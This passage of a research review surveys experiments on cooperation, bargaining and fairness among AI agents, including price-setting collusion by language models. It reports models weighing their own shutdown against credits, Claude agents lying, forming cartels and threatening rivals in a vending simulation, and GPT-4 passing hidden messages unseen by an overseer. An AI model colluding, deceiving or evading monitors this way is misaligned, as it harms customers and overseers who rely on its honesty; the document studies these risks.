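METR relied heavily on what the agents wrote as they reasoned, which may not fully explain their actions. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) instead changed the situation and looked for changes in behaviour. In their simulation, a model earns credits for work, pays 10 credits a round to keep running, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of work that pay different amounts to itself and another model. Perrault and Wilder varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

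GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's July test, valued credits for its own "continuation" as highly as credits for itself. It was often willing to shut down if this gave its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never when the same description used the word "fork" instead. The change of word does not affect what the model stands to gain, so Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence that its concern for the other model goes beyond self-interest. The model also gave more to others when future partners would see its choices, which suggests that it responds to reputation as well.

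GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 usually valued other models' credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public had little effect. It was less protective of a model that spent its spare credits on video games.

These results suggest that disposition and incentives both matter, to different degrees in different models. However, the dispositions were easy to change. When told they were in an evaluation that would be run many times and scored on average credits, GPT-5.6 Sol became much less generous and Claude Fable 5.1 started to favour copies of itself. Perrault and Wilder caution that the behaviour of current models depends strongly on how a task is framed, so results from one simulation may not predict what these models do elsewhere.

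### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason before answering were often less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four companies with and without reasoning. In their public goods game, four players could each contribute to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. Each unit contributed therefore returned only half a unit to the player who gave it. The models cooperated this often in 100 single-round games of each kind:

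| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, but Li and Shirado saw a similar effect within a single model. When they made GPT-4o reason through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 percent. Contributing nothing earns a player the most in a single round, so reasoning only about one's own points leads to that choice. Claude's cooperation hardly changed, which shows that reasoning does not always lead to defection.

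The same game over ten rounds illustrates the case for rules. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too. But the more copies of o1 a group had, the worse it did. Players ended with an average of 3,932 points in groups of four GPT-4o agents and 740 in groups of four o1 agents.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always joined the group with sanctions. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and joined the group with sanctions only 28 percent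 of the time. Rules may therefore do little to restrain uncooperative agents that can opt out of them.

Sanctions could also leave agents worse off. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. Only punishment can explain this, because contributions increase the group's total and rewards leave it unchanged, while each token spent on punishment also removes 3 from its target, for a combined loss of 4.

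These models are now old, and later results do not show a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. In CoopEval, recent models mostly defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous in Perrault and Wilder's simulation, and the agents in OpenAI's test shared information freely. How developers train a model seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

### Training one agent to persuade the rest

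If training can make agents cooperative, one cooperative agent may be able to influence others that have had no such training. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once* with a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two teams of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, team members argued in turn about what to do and then voted. Each team gained 3 if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three rounds counted for 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

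The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on arguments for cooperation written by a larger model. A team of five ordinary Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained agent, which they call a seed, raised this to 62.2 percent, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6 percent. The seed's arguments mattered more than its vote, since cooperation fell to 38 percent when a lone seed could announce its choice but not explain it. Training Qwen on general reasoning instead had little effect, and a team of five agents trained this way cooperated in only 31 percent of rounds.

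A careful prompt can sometimes work even better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had less influence than the seed under ordinary instructions, but more when told to cooperate. However, only the person who runs an agent can give it such a prompt.

The effect partly lasted after the seeds left. When ordinary agents replaced the three seeds in teams that had reached stable cooperation, the cooperation rate fell from 100 to 82.5 percent. Agents could still see the outcomes of earlier rounds, so the remaining ones may have been continuing a pattern that worked rather than following a new norm.

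Persuasion can also spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained another seed agent to argue against cooperation and put it in a team of Llama 3.1 8B agents, cooperation dropped from 62 to 13 percent.

### Does trained cooperation survive exploitation?

The seeds did well in a different simulation, in which 100 agents had to trade sugar and spice to survive. All the agents were instructed to exploit others. Ordinary Qwen agents completed 21.6 percent of their trades and mostly starved, while trained agents completed 91.5 percent and mostly survived. The training held up against instructions to be selfish. But the trained agents met only each other, so the test does not show how they would do against agents that actually exploit them.

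Hsing and colleagues' choice of training examples is concerning. They kept examples in which an agent cooperated on principle, whatever the other team did, and removed those involving retaliation. Against a team that always defects, a team that always cooperates would lose 150 points over the ten rounds, twice what it would lose by defecting. Their measure of welfare, the two teams' combined score, would hide this because one team's gain of 6 cancels the other's loss of 6, making the exploited team appear to have improved the result. They acknowledge that they did not test the method against strategic deception.

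Greater ability can make agents harder to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent about the lies, but it could have noticed the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. But greater suspicion could have made the groups with unshared information do worse, because they needed to believe a single member who disagreed. Anthropic argues that people handle this problem with reputation, courts and peer review, which agents do not yet have.

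Training agents to resist exploitation can have side effects. Anderson describes how Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson expects other kinds of training to cause different problems. Agents rewarded for the group's success may defer to the group too readily, while agents rewarded for their own contribution may free-ride or claim credit for others' work.

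Reciprocity may avoid both extremes, but it needs a record of a partner's past behavior, and agents that are easy to copy or restart may not have one.

### What would separate the two views

An experiment could compare copies of a model with and without cooperative training, and give half of each group access to contracts. All the agents would then train further on their own payoffs, with partners from other developers and some skilled exploiters. If disposition is enough, the agents with cooperative training should still cooperate without contracts, without falling far behind the exploiters. If cooperation depends mainly on rules, it should fade without contracts and survive with them, whatever the earlier training. Cooperative training might also make agents more willing to accept a good contract, in which case agents with both the training and access to contracts would do best.

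Perrault and Wilder's methods could show which motives remained. An agent that cooperates only for its reputation should stop when no future partner will learn what it did. Researchers could also give two copies of a model opposing rewards. An agent that helps its copy because the two share a goal should then stop, while one that values the group as an end in itself should continue.

The agents would also have to treat the situation as real. In 19 percent of its ordinary responses, GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation. Even when the researchers told it that it was in an evaluation, it mentioned this only 46 percent of the time, so an agent that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it.

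Researchers cannot determine in a laboratory how strongly the market will reward selfish agents. They could instead follow successive versions of commercial agents that bargain with each other, and compare platforms that enforce agreements with platforms that do not.

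## Which cooperative outcome, and fair to whom?

Training or rules can make agents willing to cooperate, but the agents may still want different cooperative outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't show this problem because mutual cooperation is the obvious goal. In most negotiations, many outcomes are better than conflict, and repetition, contracts and readable programs can each sustain almost any of them.

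### Rival standards of fairness

Suppose Row and Column must choose between two plans, and a plan goes ahead only if both choose it:

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses A** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Agreeing on either plan is an equilibrium, and both plans are on the Pareto frontier. Plan A is better by the utilitarian standard, which compares the players' total (8 against 6). It is also better by the Nash bargaining solution, proposed by John Nash in 1950, which multiplies the players' gains over what they would get without a deal (12 against 9). Plan B is better by the egalitarian standard, which compares the gains of the player who gains least (3 against 2). If Row's designer chose the utilitarian standard and Column's chose the egalitarian one, Row plays A, Column plays B, and both get nothing.

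The players could compromise by using a lottery. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same share of the most it could get from a deal. Here, that means choosing A 60 percent of the time, which gives Row 4.8 and Column 2.4 on average, or 80 percent of each player's maximum. But the players would first have to agree on this standard.

The choice of units also matters, because there is no fixed scale for comparing two agents' payoffs. If we multiply all of Column's payoffs by 5, A is worth (6, 10) and B is worth (3, 15). B is now best under the utilitarian standard, and A is best under the egalitarian one. The Nash solution stays the same, but it depends on what each agent could get without a deal. In the original units, it switches to B if Column could get more than 1 on its own, so an agent can sometimes gain by improving its fallback.

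### When agents follow different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents separately on different standards. The problem is easy if the game is symmetric. If two plans pay (3, 2) and (2, 3), for example, flipping a coin between them satisfies every standard that treats the players alike. But in an asymmetric game, reasonable standards can recommend different outcomes.

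Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, which takes the other agent's learning into account, and with a version of tit-for-tat that learns one policy for cooperating under a chosen standard and another for punishing defectors. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. They cooperated less in a repeated choice between plans worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), and in a version of the Coin Game where cooperation benefits one player more. The drop was slight when the agents shared a standard and sharp when they did not. LOLA has no explicit standard, but in the choice between plans, its training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other.

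In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents also punished partners who were only following another impartial standard. To prevent this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only what still looks like defection.

Scores ran from 0 for failure to 1 for the best possible result under one of the standards. Pairs of agents with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent held which standard. Two agents that accepted both standards scored 0.91. In the choice between plans, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had nothing in common.

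But flexible agents are easier to exploit. In the example with plans A and B, two flexible players might choose each plan half the time, which gives Row an average of 4.5 and Column 2.5. Row can get 6 by insisting on A if Column is flexible, and Column can get 3 by insisting on B if Row is flexible. If both insist, both get 0. The designers therefore face a game of chicken over which standard to adopt. Stastny and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, showing that beyond a certain point, an agent can work well with more standards only by becoming exploitable.

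### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that both sides can accept without settling what is fair. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can send the army to demand the desert or hold back:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
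|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also negotiate without raising armies. The payoffs would be the same, except that if both demanded the desert, there would be no war and each would get 1. The commissions would never choose this by themselves, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

The parliaments can therefore agree to instruct their commissions to raise no army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. Each commission faces the same decision as before with different labels, so it should decide in the same way. If the commissions would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case the result is unchanged. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one, since a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion.

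A simple agreement to refrain would also prevent war, but each country may expect its rival to back down, in which case agreeing would mean accepting 1 instead of 2. Both countries can accept the new instructions because whichever country would have won the desert still wins it. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, and war breaks out once in 16 times. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know these probabilities. They need only assume that the commissions ignore dominated options and play the same way in games that differ only in their labels.

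A related idea is to simulate the conflict. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes two countries that cannot divide a territory but trust the same war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and war costs each side 2. On average, fighting is worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second, while accepting the result of one simulated war is worth 6 and 4.

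Another version, called a surrogate goal, redirects threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing others from burning money. Someone who wants a concession can then threaten to burn their own money instead of spending it to hurt the agent's user. If they carry out the threat, the user is unharmed. For this to work, the agent has to respond to both kinds of threat the same way. The researchers tried four ways of getting language-model agents to do this, and found that fine-tuning and scaffolding (extra software that structures the model's decisions) worked better than simple prompting.

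### Safe for both, better for one

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the method to players who can pay each other. The players choose "tokens" instead of real moves, after committing to what they will do and pay for each combination of tokens. Applied to plans A and B, with payoffs in money, their method can produce this game:

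| | Column picks token A | Column picks token B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks token A** | 6, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Row picks token B** | 4, 0 | 5, 3 |

If both pick token B, they carry out plan A and Row pays Column 1, which gives (5, 3). If they disagree, they carry out plan A with probability one half and Column pays Row 1, for an average of (4, 0). Each of Row's new payoffs is 4 plus a third of the old one, and Column's payoffs haven't changed. The players therefore have the same reasons for choosing A or B as before, and neither can end up worse off.

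But all the gains go to Row. Column's payoff of 2 under plan A can't rise without hurting Row, because A already has the largest total. Column's other payoffs are 0 and 3, and stretching or shrinking the scale around 2 would lower one of them, so this method cannot help Column. The players have avoided arguing about fairness, but Column may well consider the result unfair.

An outsider could help both players gain. The players would always carry out plan A, then make payments so that each ends up with what the original game would have given them. This leaves a surplus of 2 if both pick token B, and 8 if they disagree. They can sell the right to this surplus in advance and split the price. A buyer who expects them to disagree half the time and both pick B a quarter of the time would value it at 4.5. The sale must not affect how they play, so they have to make it before committing to any strategy.

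Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 moves. Payments between players made safe improvements larger and much more common. Real disputes may be quite different from random games, though. Many games also have several safe improvements that favour different players, who then have to bargain over which one to use. Payments tend to make this harder because they let the players fight over how to divide the gains.

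Making conflict less harmful could also tempt agents to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, expects agents to accept a safe improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to bargain harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that keep their original demands but propose a better outcome if those demands clash. It gives conditions under which each agent would choose such a program. One condition is that each agent can check how the other's program would have behaved if the agent doing the checking had refused to take part, which may be difficult for large neural networks.

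### What private information prevents

So far, both players have known all the payoffs. When they don't, each has a reason to misrepresent what a deal is worth to it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this incentive can make full efficiency impossible even in a simple sale.

Suppose a seller and a buyer each privately value an item at an amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values the item more. One way to encourage them to state their values honestly is to charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can get a better price by lying, because each one's price depends only on what the other says. But whoever runs the scheme must cover the difference, which averages 1/6 per meeting, as much as the buyer and seller together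 would gain on average from trading.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme can do this with a smaller subsidy. More generally, suppose the two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value in each range is possible. Then no voluntary scheme without a subsidy can both make honesty an equilibrium and ensure that every worthwhile trade happens. This result applies to every bargaining game, because any equilibrium of such a game has an equivalent scheme in which both sides tell the truth.

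In this example, the best possible scheme trades only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. In one such scheme, both name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller who values the item at 0.5 asks for 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 offers 0.55, so they miss a deal that would have helped both. The scheme still captures about 84 percent of the possible gains.

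An honest seller would ask for 0.5 and make the sale at 0.525. The seller would then gain 0.025 and the buyer 0.175, so the seller's honesty makes the sale possible but gives most of the benefit to the less honest buyer. Developers who want their agents to bargain well therefore have a reason not to make them fully honest.

The share of possible gains lost to private information depends on the situation. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that if the two values are independent, the best scheme always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. If the values are correlated, balanced-budget schemes cannot guarantee any fixed share, according to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026). The original theorem assumes that people are not averse to risk, but Garratt and Pycia,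 in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that fully efficient trade is possible if they are sufficiently risk-averse. The theorem also assumes that neither side can prove its value, so agents that could verify each other's goals might avoid the problem.

### Combining rankings

Groups often have to choose among options that have no price. Suppose one person ranks three policies in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

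The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Second, the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Third, no single person's ranking may always decide the result. The theorem doesn't cover rules that also use the strength of people's preferences, but those rules have to compare strengths between people, which brings back the problem of units.

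### Learning a rule from votes

We can't prove mathematically which of these conditions people would rather give up, but machine learning can help search for a compromise that they accept in practice. Koster and colleagues (2022) used it in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* to find a rule for sharing money. Groups of four people played an online game in which some began each round with more coins than others. They could keep their coins or put them in a shared pot, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it. After trying two rules, the players voted for one.

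Suppose one player contributes 5 of their 10 coins, and three others each contribute both of their 2 coins. The pot grows from 11 to 17.6. Equal division gives everyone 4.4. Division in proportion to the amount each player contributed gives the richer player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Division in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed gives the richer player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each.

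The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win votes from these simulated players. When real people voted, most of them preferred the learned rule to the standard alternatives. The rule mostly rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and gave little to those who contributed less than about half.

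The vote shows that the rule was popular, but a popular rule can still be unfair. Three poorer players can outvote a richer one, so a system trained to win votes may learn to neglect a minority. The result also comes from a game with small stakes, where everyone could see who contributed what. In a 2025 follow-up by Koster and several co-authors, a learned system shared out a common resource that lasted only if people gave some of it back. It was more generous when the resource was plentiful, and it temporarily cut off people who gave nothing back. Based on this behaviour, the researchers wrote a similar rule that they could explain to players, and the players preferred it.

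### Drafting common ground

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps groups write a statement that all their members can support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes how it works. Participants write down their opinions on a political or social question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how much each participant would support each draft. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts and shows the group the winner. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to revise it.

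The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The preference was modest, but it suggests that a model can summarise a disagreement at least as well as the human mediators in the study. The revised statements included minority views as well as the majority's.

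Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data and the method of combining opinions already contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The simulated election is an example, since by Arrow's theorem any voting rule gives up something people might reasonably want. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM website, argues that AI should support the relationships between participants. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform people about the issue, so a group can agree on a statement that rests on a shared mistake.

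*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) answers part of this criticism by defining common ground more narrowly, as what participants can accept for the purposes of discussion, even if they do not deeply believe it. A statement could also set out where they still disagree, as an agenda for further talks. This seems a more realistic goal. Row and Column could both endorse a statement that they should cooperate and treat each other fairly, and still be unable to choose between plans A and B.

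Deliberation also takes time, because people have to read and respond to each draft. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives do this for them. More people could then take part, but each representative would have to predict how its user would respond to arguments the user has never heard. In the original experiments, people could reject a bad prediction by criticising the draft. If a representative also writes the criticism, its user may never notice the mistake.

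## When cooperation between AI agents harms everyone else

An agreement can be fair to all its parties and still harm other people, so skill at cooperating is not good in itself. Dafoe and colleagues raised this objection to their own agenda, warning that agents could use the same skill to fix prices, exclude outsiders or make threats.

### Price-fixing as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two shops, Row and Column, sell the same item. Each pays $1 per item and $2 a day in rent, and charges either $2 or $3. Six customers a day want one item each, but two of them won't pay more than $2.50. If the prices differ, everyone goes to the cheaper shop except one customer, who lives next door to the other shop and will pay $3.

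| Row's price | Column's price | Row's profit | Column's profit | Customers' loss compared with low prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $1 | $1 | – |
| $2 | $3 | $3 | $0 | $1 |
| $3 | $2 | $0 | $3 | $1 |
| $3 | $3 | $2 | $2 | $5 |

The profits are the same as the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation and the low price as defection. When both shops charge $3, they earn $2 more between them than when both charge $2. Four customers pay $1 extra, and the two who stop buying each lose a purchase that was worth 50 cents more to them than the $2 price. Of the $5 that customers lose in total, $2 goes to the shops and $3 goes to no one, because two worthwhile sales no longer happen.

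Moving to the high price is a Pareto improvement if we count only the shops, but not if we also count the customers. The tools that support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can also keep prices high. If there is at least an even chance of another day's trading, grim trigger can keep both prices at $3. A contract under which a shop that cuts its price pays the other $1.50 can do the same.

### Language models that set prices

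In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Each was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was a machine, and the agents could not send messages. Prices still rose above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium price if the firms set prices only once.

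Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices and profits. One prompt contained an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while another contained a statement that lower prices usually sell more. The first led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopolist owning both firms. Agents given the first prompt also had the information that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt's effect did not come from new information.

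To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had the first time. This is good evidence that the prospect of retaliation helps keep prices up, as it does in a human cartel. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar experiment with groups of three to eight agents. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public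 listings board.

Anthropic counts both results as collusion and attributes them partly to how alike the agents are. The private-channel result is clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic does not say how far above cost the matched prices were.

Newer replications show that the effect varies between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt, but in only 29 percent with the second. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used markets with four sellers, where collusion should be harder. A seller in these markets can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price from 2.05 to 1.50, which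 leaves each rival with 0.08, about what everyone earns under competition. Even so, four copies of Claude earned 79 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, four of Gemini 72 percent and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT sellers earned none of it, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

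More capable models may make the problem worse. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people and language models designed pricing rules for the same market. An older Llama model's rules led to lower prices than people's rules, while those of GLM-5, a much stronger model, led to the highest prices when it reasoned first.

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns simpler software. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began using adaptive pricing algorithms around 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28 percent. Lee notes that margins rose only after both stations had adopted the software.

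### Exclusion and threats

Cooperation can also harm outsiders without raising any prices. Dafoe and colleagues point out that reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust each other, and that greater unity within a country can endanger its rivals. Groups may work together to take wealth from the rest of society instead of producing more.

Coercion draws on the same abilities as cooperation. An agent that understands what others want can also find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Suppose an agent can make someone lose 5 by giving up 1 itself, and demands 4 not to do it. Once the victim has refused, the agent would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so the victim can safely refuse. But if the agent can bind itself in advance to do the damage if the victim refuses, the victim does better to give up 4 than to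 lose 5. Agents that learn to influence their partners can discover extortion without anyone teaching them.

Removing all coercion would make cooperation harder, because cooperation often depends on the threat of punishment. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments by one side alone. That seems right for threats, because a victim would not agree to be threatened. But joint commitments don't protect customers from cartels, because the members can form a cartel without their customers' agreement.

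### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures in groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the drivers who pulled to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals miss a Pareto improvement. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually in secret and at someone else's expense.

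A remedy for miscoordination or conflict can make collusion easier. Communication would have helped the drivers, but it also let Anthropic's agents agree on minimum prices. Shared conventions help agents coordinate, but can also let them settle on a high price without communicating. Binding contracts can prevent a damaging conflict or hold a cartel together. Conversely, restricting messages to stop collusion also stops agents from resolving honest misunderstandings.

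The conflict between remedies also matters for AI safety. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work, and these methods fail if the two systems cooperate against the people relying on them. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26 percent of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. Less capable models did so less often.

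### Varying the models

If similarity makes collusion easier, using different models might prevent it. Lee tested this with models from four companies, running every combination of two sellers using one model and two using another, plus a market with one seller using each model. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical models. Two-model markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with a high price and the others followed just below it. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that followed it, so a regulator that punished only the seller that raised the price would miss the sellers that gained most.

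Some differences between AI sellers seem to reduce collusion more than others. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two copies of a DeepSeek model that sought long-run profit raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one seller sought only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less information about past prices. Pairing the model with a simple learning algorithm also prevented lasting collusion. But pairing it with a smaller language model left prices 21 percent above the competitive level, as the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

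### Making dealings visible

Oversight can curb collusion, but its effect depends on what other threats the agents face. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five AI sellers and five AI buyers trade metal that was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. The sellers could message each other. The average price was $90.52, close to the competitive price of $90. It fell to $86.24 when the sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages and could punish collusion. It rose to $96.26 when the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down sellers with poor margins, and adding the overseer lowered it only to $96.16.

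*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) combined visibility with penalties. Two firms chose how much of several goods to produce, and could collude by dividing the markets between them. Public rules listed the penalties, and software monitored the market, imposed the penalties and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. The experiment is strong evidence that the combination reduces collusion, but it does not show how much visibility achieves without penalties.

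Sellers need to see each other's prices to match them or punish a price cut. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing only occasionally, moved towards the competitive price. A regulator therefore can't predict what a company's agent will charge by inspecting only its model and prompt. The regulator also needs records from more than one firm, and can't rely on agents' written reasoning. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a study in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

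### Designing markets for buyers

A marketplace can make undercutting more profitable. Suppose a platform sent all six customers to the cheaper shop, including the customer next door to its rival. A shop that undercut the other would then earn $4 instead of $3. With grim trigger, the high price would last only if the chance of another day's trading was at least two-thirds, up from one half. Keppo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that steering customers to cheaper sellers can break up collusion between simple learning algorithms.

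With language models, researchers have tested adding sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Five is not a safe number in general, since Anthropic saw collusion in groups of up to eight. Garra compared a new seller with two other remedies. The table shows where prices ended up, with 0 percent as the competitive price and 100 percent as the monopoly price:

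| Remedy | Prompt stressing profit | Prompt mentioning lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | −17% |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 24% | −4% |
| Damages that grow with overcharging | 8% | −9% |
| Third seller with random prices | −37% | −57% |

The third seller's prices varied around the old competitive price. The last row uses the competitive price for a market that includes this seller, which is lower. The agents did not know the formula for damages and saw only its effect on their profits. The ranking is tentative because each combination had only seven runs.

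Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. The instruction pushed GPT-5-mini's prices below the competitive level in tests by Keppo and colleagues, but made no reliable difference in tests by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. A company that profits from high prices also has little reason to give the instruction.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) studies how platforms and sellers can each learn to exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping assistants, and so harm buyers without making an agreement.

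### Whose welfare counts

All these remedies require telling harmful cooperation from useful cooperation. The most direct test is whether the cooperation improves the welfare of everyone it affects. By this test the two shops should compete, even though training them on their combined profit would teach them to charge $3. The test does not always favour competition. In a model of an online marketplace, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that sellers' learning algorithms produce a higher total benefit than full competition when customers find it hard to compare products.

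None of these pricing experiments trained sellers to account for buyers' welfare, and companies would have little reason to train them that way, so a regulator or platform would probably have to apply the test.

### The case for cooperative skill

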